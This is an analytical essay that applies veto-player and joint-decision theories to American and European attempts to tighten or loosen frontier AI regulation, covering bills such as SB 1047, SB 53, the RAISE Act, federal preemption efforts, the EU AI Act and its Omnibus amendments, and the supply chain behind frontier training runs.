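Suppose the President's ideal point is 1 on the scale of strictness from 0 to 10. The veto pivot is at 2, the filibuster pivot for tightening is at 3, the median legislator is at 5 and the filibuster pivot for loosening is at 7. The median legislator can then get these results:

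| Existing law | New law |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4 |
| 1 | 3 |
| Anything from 2 to 7 | No change |
| 8 | 6 |
| 9 | 5 |

If the law is at 1, the President will veto any increase, and the veto pivot will accept nothing stricter than 3. If the law is at 8, the filibuster pivot for loosening will accept nothing laxer than 6. No change is possible if the law is between 2 and 7, a range called the gridlock interval.

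The filibuster alone would protect laws from 3 to 7. The President's veto extends that range down to 2, so it adds protection only for lax laws. Under a President who wanted strict rules, the veto would instead protect some laws above 7. The American system therefore blocks change in both directions, but not equally at any given time. Under a President who dislikes AI regulation, tightening the law takes more votes than loosening it.

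*Revolving Gridlock*, a book that builds on Krehbiel's theory, illustrates the gridlock interval with the minimum wage. In 1977 Congress approved a series of increases that brought the wage to $3.35 an hour in 1981. For most of the next decade, liberal senators could have filibustered a cut, and President Reagan would have vetoed an increase. Inflation eventually ended the deadlock by pushing the wage's value outside the interval, and Congress raised it in 1989 under another Republican President.

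Krehbiel (1996) showed in *Institutional and Partisan Sources of Gridlock* that gridlock can occur even when one party controls both Congress and the presidency, as Republicans did in 2025 and 2026.

Early tests gave Krehbiel's theory only weak support. Gray and Jenkins (2017), in *Pivotal Politics and the ideological content of Landmark Laws*, thought this was because researchers had included laws unrelated to the divide between liberals and conservatives. After separating the two kinds, they found that Congress passed fewer ideological laws when the gridlock interval was wider, as Krehbiel had predicted, but more non-ideological ones.

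This makes the theory's application to AI uncertain. Both parties are split over AI, so a single line from left to right may not describe senators' views well. Magazinnik also notes that the model omits parties and interest groups. Party leaders and committee chairs decide which bills get a vote, and they stopped most federal AI proposals of this period before any filibuster or veto could.

### What the states passed, and what they gave up

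State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, a California bill, was the most ambitious American attempt to regulate frontier AI in 2024. It would have applied to models that used more than 10²⁶ operations in training and cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan before training began and be able to shut the model down completely. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as an attack that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. Outside auditors would have reviewed them every year, and the state's attorney general could have sued them.

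Wiener made concessions before the final votes, dropping a proposed new state agency and limiting the attorney general's power to sue before any harm occurred. The Assembly then passed the bill 48 to 16, and the Senate approved the amended version 30 to 9.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was being used for something risky. An override would have needed 54 votes in the Assembly, where the bill was six short, and 27 in the Senate, where it had enough support. The legislature didn't attempt one.

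Exactly a year later Newsom signed SB 53, another of Wiener's bills. It requires large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, and may not punish employees who warn of a catastrophic danger. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. SB 53 does not ban the release of unreasonably dangerous models, and it does not require audits or the ability to shut a model down.

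New York's RAISE Act lost its strongest provision too. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendments removed the ban, cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, and brought most of the text into line with SB 53. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is shorter than SB 53's.

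Hochul's case shows how the power to veto can change a law without stopping it. Both governors accepted some regulation of frontier AI but rejected rules that would have let the state punish a company for releasing a model the state considered too dangerous. Newsom's veto left California without a frontier AI law for a year, while Hochul got most of what she wanted by negotiating.

Illinois followed with SB 315. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reported that lawyers at DLA Piper saw the California, New York and Illinois laws as models for a federal draft based on published safety plans, audits and incident reports. In Connecticut, Governor Ned Lamont signed SB 5, a broad AI law, after a technology trade group asked him to veto it, arguing that it would add to a "fragmented regulatory environment" (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA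 Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

Utah's HB 286, sponsored by the Republican representative Doug Fiefia, would have required large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. Those with popular chatbots that children might use would also have needed a child protection plan. A House committee approved the bill without dissent. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the Republican leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) recounts. The bill then died in the Senate.

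The White House has no formal role in making Utah's laws, so a theory that counts only constitutional veto players would leave out the one that seems to have mattered most. The White House's influence may not last. In June Fiefia defeated a sitting state senator in a Republican primary by 69.5 per cent to 30.5. Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Fiefia had withdrawn the bill and plans to reintroduce it next session.

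### Attempts to loosen the rules

The boldest attempt to loosen AI regulation was a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. The House of Representatives passed it in 2025 as part of a huge budget bill. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, then promoted a version that would have taken federal funding away from states that enforced such laws. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

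Here a veto point blocked deregulation, because the Senate rejected a moratorium that the House had approved. The filibuster played no part, since the moratorium was in a reconciliation bill, a type of budget bill that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. Republicans had 53 seats and could have kept the moratorium without any Democratic votes, but too many of them disliked it. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, proposed removing it. The final vote overstates the opposition, because Cruz himself voted for removal after a compromise with Blackburn collapsed.

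Supporters of preemption soon tried again. Butler's *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* (2025) quotes Cruz saying in September that his idea was "not at all dead". By November, Quinlan's *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025) was reporting a new Republican push. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that an attempt to add preemption to the annual defence bill also failed.

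President Trump turned to the powers he already had. On 11 December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. On 1 July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override state AI laws that conflicted with them.

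Neither measure displaces a state law, since only a court or Congress can do that. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes EPIC's argument that the Federal Trade Commission lacks that authority. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia objected to the administration's approach, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

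Colorado did loosen its law. Its 2024 AI Act required companies to take reasonable care that AI didn't discriminate unlawfully in important decisions about people, such as hiring and lending. Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department sued. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies on telling people when companies use AI. The privacy group EPIC complained that the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

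The lawsuits may have led Colorado to act sooner, but the state's own politicians already had doubts. Polis had asked for changes when he signed the 2024 Act, and legislators had postponed its start to 30 June 2026. If they had failed to agree on a replacement, the stricter 2024 Act would have taken effect. Colorado's veto points would therefore have protected it if anyone with a veto had been willing to block the replacement.

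The Act never limited frontier development, so its replacement is weak evidence of how easily a state would abandon such a limit. It does show that veto points can't protect a law when both the legislature and the governor want to weaken it.

### Federal bills that would do both

By 2026 members of Congress had begun to combine the two goals. On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Under the draft, frontier developers with revenue above $500 million would have to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks and hire licensed auditors every six months. They could face fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation. In exchange, states could no longer regulate how developers build models, though they could still regulate how people use them.

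Both the preemption and the new duties would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them. Fiefia was not reassured, saying three years is "a lifetime in AI".

The compromise had little support outside the technology industry. Software and technology trade groups backed it, but the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, and several consumer groups objected to its preemption of state laws. The Democratic co-chairs of a House commission on AI said it could not be the basis for productive talks. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the former Democratic congressman Brad Carson said the bill would turn the existing floor on state legislation into a federal ceiling.

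Committees were another obstacle, because the draft covered so many subjects that as many as eight House committees could have claimed a part in it. Obernolte and Trahan therefore split it up, and the House Science Committee approved 11 of the resulting bills in July. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none had reached the House floor by mid-September, and Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow".

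The rules for frontier developers went into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Section 9(b) would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the state laws on frontier AI.

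On 19 November, 16 days after Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections, Trahan published a summary of a rewritten version with "floor preemption", which would override only state laws that protect people less than the federal one. The June draft gave developers 15 days to report an ordinary safety incident, and the original Section 9(b) would have barred states from setting a shorter deadline. If the federal deadline stayed at 15 days, floor preemption would let New York keep its 72-hour deadline, but a state that allowed 30 days would have to shorten its deadline to 15.

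Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) wrote in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Trahan might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Her new version would also require more incident reporting and add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. She had not released the full text by the end of November. If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, someone will have to introduce it again.

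Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relayed a Reuters report that John Thune, the Republican majority leader, was negotiating a stronger measure with Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Their draft would override state AI laws and let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, although the developer could appeal to a federal court. The senators had published no text by mid-September, and Thune and Cruz will lose control of the Senate's agenda in January.

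### Which attempts succeeded

| Attempt | Direction | Where it stopped | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Tighten | Governor's veto, September 2024 | Failed |
| California SB 53 | Tighten | It did not stop | Law, much weaker than SB 1047 |
| New York RAISE Act | Tighten | It did not stop | Law, weakened at the governor's request |
| Illinois SB 315 | Tighten | It did not stop | Passed |
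| Connecticut SB 5 | Tighten | It did not stop | Law |
| Utah HB 286 | Tighten | State Senate, after a White House letter | Failed, but its sponsor plans to try again |
| Ten-year moratorium on state laws | Loosen | US Senate, July 2025 | Failed |
| Preemption in the defence bill | Loosen | Congress, late 2025 | Failed |
| Executive Order 14365 | Loosen | It cannot displace state laws by itself | In force, but no court had struck down a state law because of it by late November 2026 |
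| Colorado's replacement Act | Loosen | It did not stop | Law |
| Great American AI Act | Both | House committees | Split into separate bills |
| FRONTIER Act | Both | House Energy and Commerce Committee | Pending, with a rewrite under way |
| Senate draft | Both | Private negotiations | No published text by mid-September 2026 |

This list is too short to give a reliable success rate, and it leaves out many minor state bills that drew little attention elsewhere. States enacted 131 AI laws in 2025 out of 1,134 bills, according to a trade group's count reported by Broadband Breakfast, and few of those concerned frontier models. Still, the list shows that American veto points can block attempts to loosen regulation as well as attempts to tighten it. In 2025 a President and a party with majorities in both chambers twice failed to get a statute through Congress to free AI companies from state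 laws.

Fewer veto points would have produced different results, but not always stricter ones. SB 1047 would have become law if California's legislature could have made laws without the governor. But if the House of Representatives could have made laws without the Senate, the moratorium would have blocked enforcement of the state laws that passed afterwards. The Senate's veto is one reason those laws are still in force. The House vote is weak evidence of what its members thought about AI, since they were voting on an entire budget.

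Without a federal statute, companies may develop frontier models without a federal licence, and states remain free to regulate. Critics of dispersed authority usually notice the first effect. Deadlock in Congress therefore favours developers in a state with no frontier law and regulators in a state that wants one. In veto player theory, each state has its own status quo and its own, often smaller, set of veto players.

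The record is a poor test of Krehbiel's two pivots in particular. None of the federal proposals in the table died in a filibuster, Trump didn't veto any of them, and most never reached a floor vote. The pivots may still have influenced the outcome, since leaders have little reason to spend time on a bill that would fall short of 60 votes. But a committee chair's reluctance would produce the same result, and it is hard to tell from outside which was the cause.

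### The Congress that meets in January 2027

Democrats won control of Congress in the midterm elections of November 2026, but Trump remains President and can still veto bills. As of 4 December, Democrats had won 260 of the 435 House seats, with two still undecided (Lee 2026, *Democrats Have Secured the Largest House Majority in More Than 30 Years*). Both undecided seats are in Louisiana, which will hold runoff elections on 12 December that Republicans are likely to win, according to CNA's *US Democrats reach 260 House seats after midterm elections*. Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate.

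If every member votes, the numbers for a Democratic bill to restrain AI are:

| Step | Votes needed | Democrats have | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 260 | 42 to spare |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 short |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 short |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 260 | 30 short |

Winning both Louisiana seats would reduce the last gap to 28. A bill Trump was willing to sign would need only four Republican senators, about one in 11. Without his signature, it would need a quarter of the Republicans in the Senate and about a sixth of those in the House.

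A Republican bill to displace state AI laws would face different obstacles. If Republicans win both Louisiana seats, they will have 175 votes in the House and 44 in the Senate. They would need 43 Democrats to pass the bill in the House and 16 to end debate in the Senate. Democratic leaders would also have to schedule the votes. If the President supports the bill, a veto isn't a risk, but that helps little when the bill needs so many Democratic votes.

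So the new Congress will find it easy to protect state laws but hard to add much to them. A simple majority of senators could remove the need for 60 votes by abolishing the filibuster, but that would not help a bill that Trump was determined to veto.

All these figures are based on each party voting as a bloc, which is doubtful for AI. Blackburn and Fiefia are Republicans who resisted preemption, while Trahan and several other Democrats supported a draft that included it. A new House caucus on AI safety has members from both parties, and both parties have backed tighter limits on chip exports. Hendrix cites a survey in which 65 per cent of Americans and 53 per cent of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. A modest bill could therefore win four Republican votes in the Senate.

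Whether the President would sign such a bill is harder to predict. He might accept audits and reporting if the bill also replaced the states' rules with a national standard. That is roughly the bargain Obernolte and Trahan made in June, and it resembles the earlier example in which veto players combined strictness with research spending. Floor preemption makes the bargain more attractive to Democrats but less attractive to developers, who would still have to follow the strictest state's rules. The election gave Trahan the votes to pass her version in the House, but it may also have led her to write one that is less likely to become law.

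Democrats also have to agree among themselves on who will be in charge. Lau and colleagues reported that some future committee chairs are lobbying against a special House panel on AI because it would take work away from their committees. At the panel discussion that Keith covered, Fiefia was not confident that Congress could pass a comprehensive AI law within 12 months, and the director of EPIC didn't expect the President to sign one in that time.

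The states may act sooner. Democrats won six more governorships, bringing their total to 30, and took full control of the government, meaning the governorship and both chambers, in six more states. A party with full control still has to satisfy its own governor, as Wiener found in California, but it doesn't need votes from the other party.

### Disclosure or delay?

None of the frontier rules described here requires a company to wait for permission before training a model. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act require developers to explain how they manage risks and to report certain incidents. A developer that publishes an honest plan and follows it can train its next model as fast as it likes.

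The penalties are also small for companies of this size. SB 53 treats a company as a large frontier developer only if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, so a fine of $1 million is less than 0.2 per cent of revenue. The federal draft's maximum of $1 million a day would come to $365 million over a year for one continuing violation. That would ruin a company with revenue of $500 million, but it is only 0.7 per cent of revenue for a company with $50 billion.

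Even SB 1047, the stronger safety law that Newsom vetoed, would have left the default rule unchanged and would not have generally limited the pace of AI development. Developers would have needed safeguards before they started training, and the ban on unreasonably dangerous releases might have made them delay some models. But they would have judged the risk themselves, and the state would mostly have acted afterwards.

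Veto points are only part of the reason American regulation was reduced to disclosure. Two governors removed or rejected the bans on dangerous releases, but neither legislature had proposed to limit how fast companies train new models. The sponsors may have expected a veto, or they may not have wanted such a limit. Most of the public argument was about safety plans, audits and liability, which suggests that few legislators were ready to slow development.

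Disclosure could still lead to delay if a company finds that it isn't ready to follow the safety plan it has to publish, or if officials act on what the company reports. Trahan's proposed rules on recursive self-improvement would come closest to addressing the pace of development, because officials would learn how much of the research AI systems were doing. Officials would need another law to act on that information. The Senate draft would let them block a model's release, but the company could keep training its successor.

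## Does joint decision-making trap European AI policy?

The European Union has passed a general law on AI, unlike the US Congress. Changing it takes the agreement of the European Commission, the European Parliament and most of the 27 member governments. In the 1980s the political scientist Fritz Scharpf argued that arrangements like this let poor policies persist, because governments that benefit from them can block any change. If he was right, the EU should find it hard to pass a law on AI and just as hard to loosen it. The AI Act took about 39 months to pass, but the EU then loosened it in about eight.

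### Scharpf's joint-decision trap

In *The Joint-Decision Trap*, Scharpf (1988) compared the European Community, the EU's forerunner, with West Germany, where the states shared many decisions with the federal government. He argued that both produced weak policies because central decisions depended directly on the consent of the member governments and because that consent had to be unanimous or nearly so.

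The first condition matters because governments have interests of their own. An American senator mainly has to please a state's voters, but the German upper house consists of state governments, which also want to protect their budgets and powers.

Many economists admired unanimity, since a decision that everyone accepts should leave nobody worse off. Scharpf thought this was true only of a first agreement. If governments can't agree on a new common policy, each stays free to act alone, so none will join unless it expects to gain. Once the policy exists, it stays in force unless they all agree to change it. A single government that still prefers it can keep it going, even though it may suit the circumstances less well every year. The others may not be able to act alone either, because common rules have displaced national ones.

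His main European example was farming. France wanted its farmers to be able to sell throughout the Community, and Germany wanted high prices for its own. The Community satisfied both by opening the market and promising to buy unsold produce at prices far above the world level. Farmers then produced far more than anyone would buy. Subsidies rose from just over 6 billion ECU (the euro's predecessor) in 1976 to 16.5 billion in 1984, yet governments made only modest changes to the policy.

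Unanimity doesn't always have this effect. Scharpf distinguished bargaining from problem-solving. In bargaining, each government accepts a proposal only if it does at least as well as it would without it. Problem-solving requires governments to share a goal and allows them to discuss how to reach it separately from who pays. A strong sense of common danger has helped some small European countries to solve problems by consensus. But Scharpf thought that such cooperation was fragile and that the Community's members had mostly bargained since the mid-1960s.

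Bargaining can still produce good policies if the winners compensate the losers. Suppose a safety rule is worth 5 to each of two governments and costs a third government 2. If the first two together pay the third 3, all three gain. Scharpf argued that such payments often fail when a loss is hard to value in money, or when a policy's costs are certain and its benefits are not. This applies well to restraint on AI, because a government with a promising AI company knows roughly what strict rules might cost it, but nobody can say which accident they would prevent.

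Governments also held on to their vetoes because they would rather accept a compromise they disliked than weaken their control over later decisions. Scharpf therefore expected that the system would neither reform gradually nor collapse unless an outside shock or a dramatic decline in its performance forced a change.

### Ways out of the trap

In *The Joint-Decision Trap Revisited* (2006), Scharpf stood by his argument for decisions that governments make together, but gave more weight to what the Commission and the European Court of Justice can impose on them. A court ruling is as hard for governments to reverse as any other common policy, because reversing it also takes broad agreement.

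Gerda Falkner, another political scientist, edited a 2011 book on possible exits from the trap in nine areas of EU policy. One exit is to find a legal basis that doesn't require unanimity. Martinsen and Falkner (2011), in *Social Policy*, described how the other governments got round British opposition to European labour laws. From the late 1980s, a legal provision let them pass rules on workers' health and safety by a qualified majority, a large majority short of unanimity. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, had thought the provision too technical to matter, but its wording was so vague that the other governments could use it to limit working hours.

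The Court provided another exit in 1998, when it ruled that healthcare counts as a service under the EU's treaties, which gave patients some right to treatment abroad at their own country's expense. Horst Seehofer, a former German health minister, was one of the ruling's fiercest critics. But governments never adopted the treaty amendment that would have kept healthcare out of the single market. Martinsen and Falkner call this a "court-decision trap", because governments can't undo the Court's rulings even when they all dislike them.

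Other contributors to *The EU's Decision Traps* found that governments had reached agreement through vague wording, opt-outs or leaving details to technical committees. Leiren, who reviewed the book, objected that most chapters examined only cases in which governments had escaped. The book therefore can't show how often they stay trapped. According to the publisher's summary on Schweitzer Online, the book also concluded that politicians can't use most of these ways out at will, so they are often unavailable when a problem is pressing.

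### How the EU passes a law on AI

Only the Commission can propose an EU law on AI, though Parliament and the member governments can ask it to. Parliament and the Council, where ministers from the 27 governments vote, must then approve the same text. They usually settle their differences in closed negotiations with the Commission, known as trilogues.

The Council can pass most laws by a qualified majority, which means 55 per cent of the states (15 of the 27) with at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. To block a law, opponents need either four or more states with over 35 per cent of the population, or 13 states of any size. Abstaining has the same effect as voting against.

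Suppose all 27 states had equal populations and wanted 27 different levels of strictness, from 1 to 27. Under unanimity, they couldn't agree to change any law between 1 and 27. Under the qualified majority rule, 18 states would have to agree, because 17 would have slightly less than 65 per cent of the population. A law at 8 could then become stricter and a law at 20 could become laxer, since 19 states would want each change. Only laws between 10 and 18 would be safe from change, so the rule makes both tightening and loosening easier than unanimity does.

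The legal basis of an EU law determines which voting rule applies. The AI Act regulates the single market, so a qualified majority was enough. A European tax on the computing power used to train AI would need every government's consent.

Scharpf's second condition therefore doesn't apply to the AI Act, at least on paper. But when governments extended majority voting in the 1980s, he doubted the change would make much difference, because they shared an interest in preserving one another's vetoes. Parliament also has far more power now than it did then, and his two conditions don't account for the need to win its approval.

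### Thirty-nine months to pass the AI Act

The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The draft banned a few uses of AI and set requirements for "high-risk" ones, such as choosing job applicants. It contained no rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, a week before the governments settled their position. Parliament then added duties for developers of "foundation models", then the usual term for general-purpose models.

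The EU's AI Act nearly failed in November 2023, when France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for AI models themselves. They wanted the law to regulate uses of AI and leave developers to follow codes of conduct, at first without penalties. Two young companies that built such models, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, had lobbied against the rules.

The three countries have about 47 per cent of the EU's population, well above the 35 per cent needed to block a law, but they still needed a fourth state to block it. They also had reasons to want the law as a whole. It would give companies one set of rules across Europe, and governments were seeking exceptions for police use of facial recognition, which Parliament wanted to restrict much more tightly.

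The negotiators reached a deal on 8 December, after three days of talks. All developers of general-purpose models would have to document their models, publish a summary of their training data and have a policy for obeying copyright law, with some exemptions for open models. Developers of models that posed a systemic risk would also have to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The deal kept codes of practice as a way for developers to show they were obeying the law.

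The three governments had wanted codes instead of binding duties, but the deal included both. If each had held a veto, they could have held out for more. France continued to object until Germany accepted the deal in late January 2024. France and Italy together have only 28 per cent of the EU's population, so without Germany they would have needed at least two more states to block it. On 2 February the ambassadors of all 27 governments backed the text. The holdouts probably gave way because they expected to lose a vote, although the unanimity resembles the habit of consensus that Scharpf described.

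Bargaining between the institutions explains little of the delay. Parliament took almost 26 months to adopt its own position, partly because its committees spent much of 2021 disputing who would lead the work. The trilogues then took less than six months. AI also changed while legislators were working, so they had to write rules for a kind that the original proposal hadn't covered.

### Eight months to loosen it

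On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments known as the AI Omnibus. The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but few people thought Europe was ready for them. Niestadt (2026), in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, reported delays in appointing national authorities and in writing the technical standards that would set out how companies could comply.

| Step | AI Act | AI Omnibus |
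|---|---|---|
| Commission's proposal | 21 April 2021 | 19 November 2025 |
| Governments' position | 6 December 2022 | 13 March 2026 |
| Parliament's position | 14 June 2023: 499 for, 28 against, 93 abstentions | 26 March 2026: 569 for, 45 against, 23 abstentions |
| Deal | 8 December 2023 | 7 May 2026 |
| Parliament's final vote | 13 March 2024: 523 for, 46 against, 49 abstentions | 16 June 2026: 423 for, 57 against, 174 abstentions |
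| Council's adoption | 21 May 2024 | 29 June 2026 |
| In force | 1 August 2024 | 27 July 2026 |

The figures for Parliament's two votes on the Omnibus come from *Sorge um Schlupfloch*, an article on the German news site Netzpolitik, and from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026).

The Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk systems used in areas such as employment, education and policing by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. The duties for AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products will start on 2 August 2028 (McGinley 2026, *EU Parliament Approves Amendments To The AI Act*). The Commission had wanted the duties to begin six or twelve months after the standards were ready, and no later than those two dates. Parliament insisted on fixed dates, as did CCIA Europe, a technology trade group. The duties therefore can't start sooner even if the standards are ready early.

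The Omnibus also tightened the law. From 2 December 2026, it bans AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent or images of child sexual abuse. The Commission hadn't proposed this ban, which Caroli's *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act* (2026) traces to the millions of sexual deepfakes produced with xAI's chatbot Grok the previous winter. The Omnibus also gave the Commission's AI Office wider enforcement powers, according to CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026).

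Parliament and the governments rejected some of the Commission's proposals to loosen the rules. The Commission had proposed exempting developers from registering certain systems that they themselves judged not to be high-risk. *Sorge um Schlupfloch* reported that both Parliament and the governments wanted to keep registration. They also agreed that developers could use sensitive personal data to correct bias only when strictly necessary, and the final law includes that condition.

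None of the main changes that Niestadt lists touched the duties of general-purpose model developers, the part of the AI Act that matters most for frontier models. The AI Office could therefore start enforcing those duties on 2 August 2026 as planned. The Omnibus shows that the EU can loosen an AI law quickly, but not that it would loosen its rules for frontier models as quickly.

### Why was loosening so much faster?

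The approaching deadline clearly hurried everyone. The Omnibus came into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk duties would have begun, and Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* said it was published "at the very last minute". The AI Act had no comparable deadline for most of its passage, and its negotiators reached a deal only as the European elections of June 2024 approached.

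But a deadline doesn't explain why the legislators chose to loosen the law, because the stricter rules would have taken effect if they had failed to agree. A blocking minority in the Council could have kept those rules just by delaying the Omnibus until August. Consumer and digital-rights groups opposed much of the proposal but could not vote on it.

The missing standards help explain why nobody used that power. Caroli writes that people widely considered it unworkable for companies to start complying before the standards were finished. Even a legislator who favoured strict rules might prefer a delay to a chaotic start. The response to the other proposals supports this explanation. The proposal to remove the registration duty, which had nothing to do with missing standards, met much more resistance. datenrecht.ch's *Digital Omnibus on AI auch im Rat verabschiedet* (2026) noted that the Omnibus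 was mainly a postponement and that its other relief for companies was more limited than expected.

The governments that voted for the delay were themselves responsible for some of the missing preparation. Scharpf had pointed out that the Community relied on its member governments to carry out its policies. A government that is slow to appoint a regulator can weaken a law without voting against it, and its slowness then becomes a reason to postpone the law. A small country may be slow because it lacks experts rather than out of bad faith.

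Legislators also had less to settle in the Omnibus. For the AI Act, they had to define the risky uses of AI, decide who was responsible for them and create a system of enforcement, while the Omnibus was mainly meant to change some dates. The Commission called its amendments technical and didn't carry out a separate impact assessment, although Niestadt reports that some of those affected disagreed that they were technical.

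The ban on sexual deepfakes is the best evidence that narrow scope mattered more than whether a change loosened or tightened the law. The ban made the law stricter, yet it passed in the same eight months as the postponement. But few politicians wanted to defend such images, and the ban was part of a bill that had to pass by August. It would probably have taken longer as a separate bill.

Parliament wanted to exempt machinery, toys, medical devices and other regulated products from the AI Act because other safety laws already covered them. Caroli says even this narrow dispute nearly derailed the negotiations a week before the deal. Only machinery gained an exemption, and 24 Chasa's *Изкуствен интелект* reports that machines must still meet an equivalent level of safety under their own rules.

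Preferences had changed too. In late 2023, governments and Parliament disagreed about whether to impose binding rules on foundation models at all. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness argued that excessive regulation held companies back, and the heads of government later called for simpler digital rules. In March 2026 Parliament and the Council adopted their positions within two weeks of each other, and both accepted the postponement. Arba Kokalari, who co-led Parliament's work on the Omnibus, welcomed the postponement as a pause for the AI Act.

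The share of voting members in favour fell from 89 per cent for Parliament's opening position in March to 65 per cent for the final text in June. Almost all of the change came from abstentions, as only 12 more members voted against. This suggests that many members had doubts about the final bargain but didn't want the old deadline to stand.

Two laws are too few to measure how much each of these causes contributed. But the deadline and the missing standards together, unlike scope and preferences alone, made the strict default so unattractive that even a divided legislature would have had a strong reason to agree. Scharpf's theory allows for this, because his trap requires at least one government with a veto to prefer the existing policy to the proposed change.

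The Omnibus also preserved the status quo in one sense. Companies had never had to obey the high-risk duties, so legislators changed the law to let existing practice continue. Most of what they postponed or weakened had not yet taken effect. The main exception was the duty to make sure that staff understand AI, which had applied since February 2025 and became less strict. The AI Act's original bans, which had applied since the same month, and its general-purpose model duties, which had applied since August 2025, both survived.

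A long delay before a rule restraining frontier AI takes effect may help the rule pass the legislature, but it also gives opponents time to seek a postponement before companies have paid to comply. If the authorities then fail to prepare, even the rule's supporters may vote to postpone it.

### The AI Liability Directive

The Commission needed nobody's agreement to abandon another of its AI proposals. In September 2022 it had proposed the AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to sue. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that a company's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output unless the company proved otherwise.

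In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Neither Parliament nor the Council had adopted a position. Axel Voss, the German member leading Parliament's work on it, objected, but Parliament couldn't keep the proposal alive by itself. The Commission completed the withdrawal later that year.

It is hard to say whether one body or many stopped this law. The Commission alone decided to withdraw the proposal, but it blamed disagreement among the other bodies, and the proposal had by then made little progress in more than two years. The Commission was also promising at the time to reduce the burden of regulation on business, so it may have had less reason to keep trying.

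The Commission can withdraw any kind of proposal, although the Court of Justice requires it to give reasons. It could have withdrawn the Omnibus too, for example if Parliament and the governments had turned it into a much stricter law. But it can't withdraw a law that has already passed, so it needed a majority in Parliament and a qualified majority of governments to postpone duties already in the AI Act. It could drop the Liability Directive on its own because the directive was still only a proposal.

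## Does frontier development itself need many actors' cooperation?

No company can literally continue frontier development by itself, though the worry about dispersed authority assumes that one can. Training a model takes many thousands of processors running for weeks or months, and the developer needs other companies to supply the processors, memory and electricity. Some of these suppliers have no real competitor. If each supplier can refuse, building a frontier model requires the agreement of many actors, as restraint does, and vetoes could hold back developers as well as their regulators.

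### What a training run depends on

Nine inputs matter most. The last column gives a rough estimate of how soon training would suffer if all suppliers of an input suddenly refused to provide it.

| Input | Suppliers | Who could refuse | When training would suffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines that print advanced chips | One, ASML | ASML; the Dutch and American governments | After several years |
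| Chip fabrication | TSMC, with Samsung far behind | The companies; the Taiwanese and American governments | Within months |
| Fast memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | The companies; the South Korean and American governments | Within months |
| Processors | Mainly Nvidia, but also Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei | The companies; the American government | Within months |
| Data centres | Five large American owners and many smaller ones | The owners | Within days, for a developer that rents |
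| Grid connection | Usually one grid operator in each region | The operator; state regulators | After a year or more |
| Local permits | Thousands of local governments | The local government; sometimes the state | After a year or more |
| Capital | Thousands of investors | Each investor; governments, for investment abroad | Within months, for a company that spends more than it earns |
| Skilled staff | Several thousand researchers and engineers | Each employee | Within weeks, if many left together |

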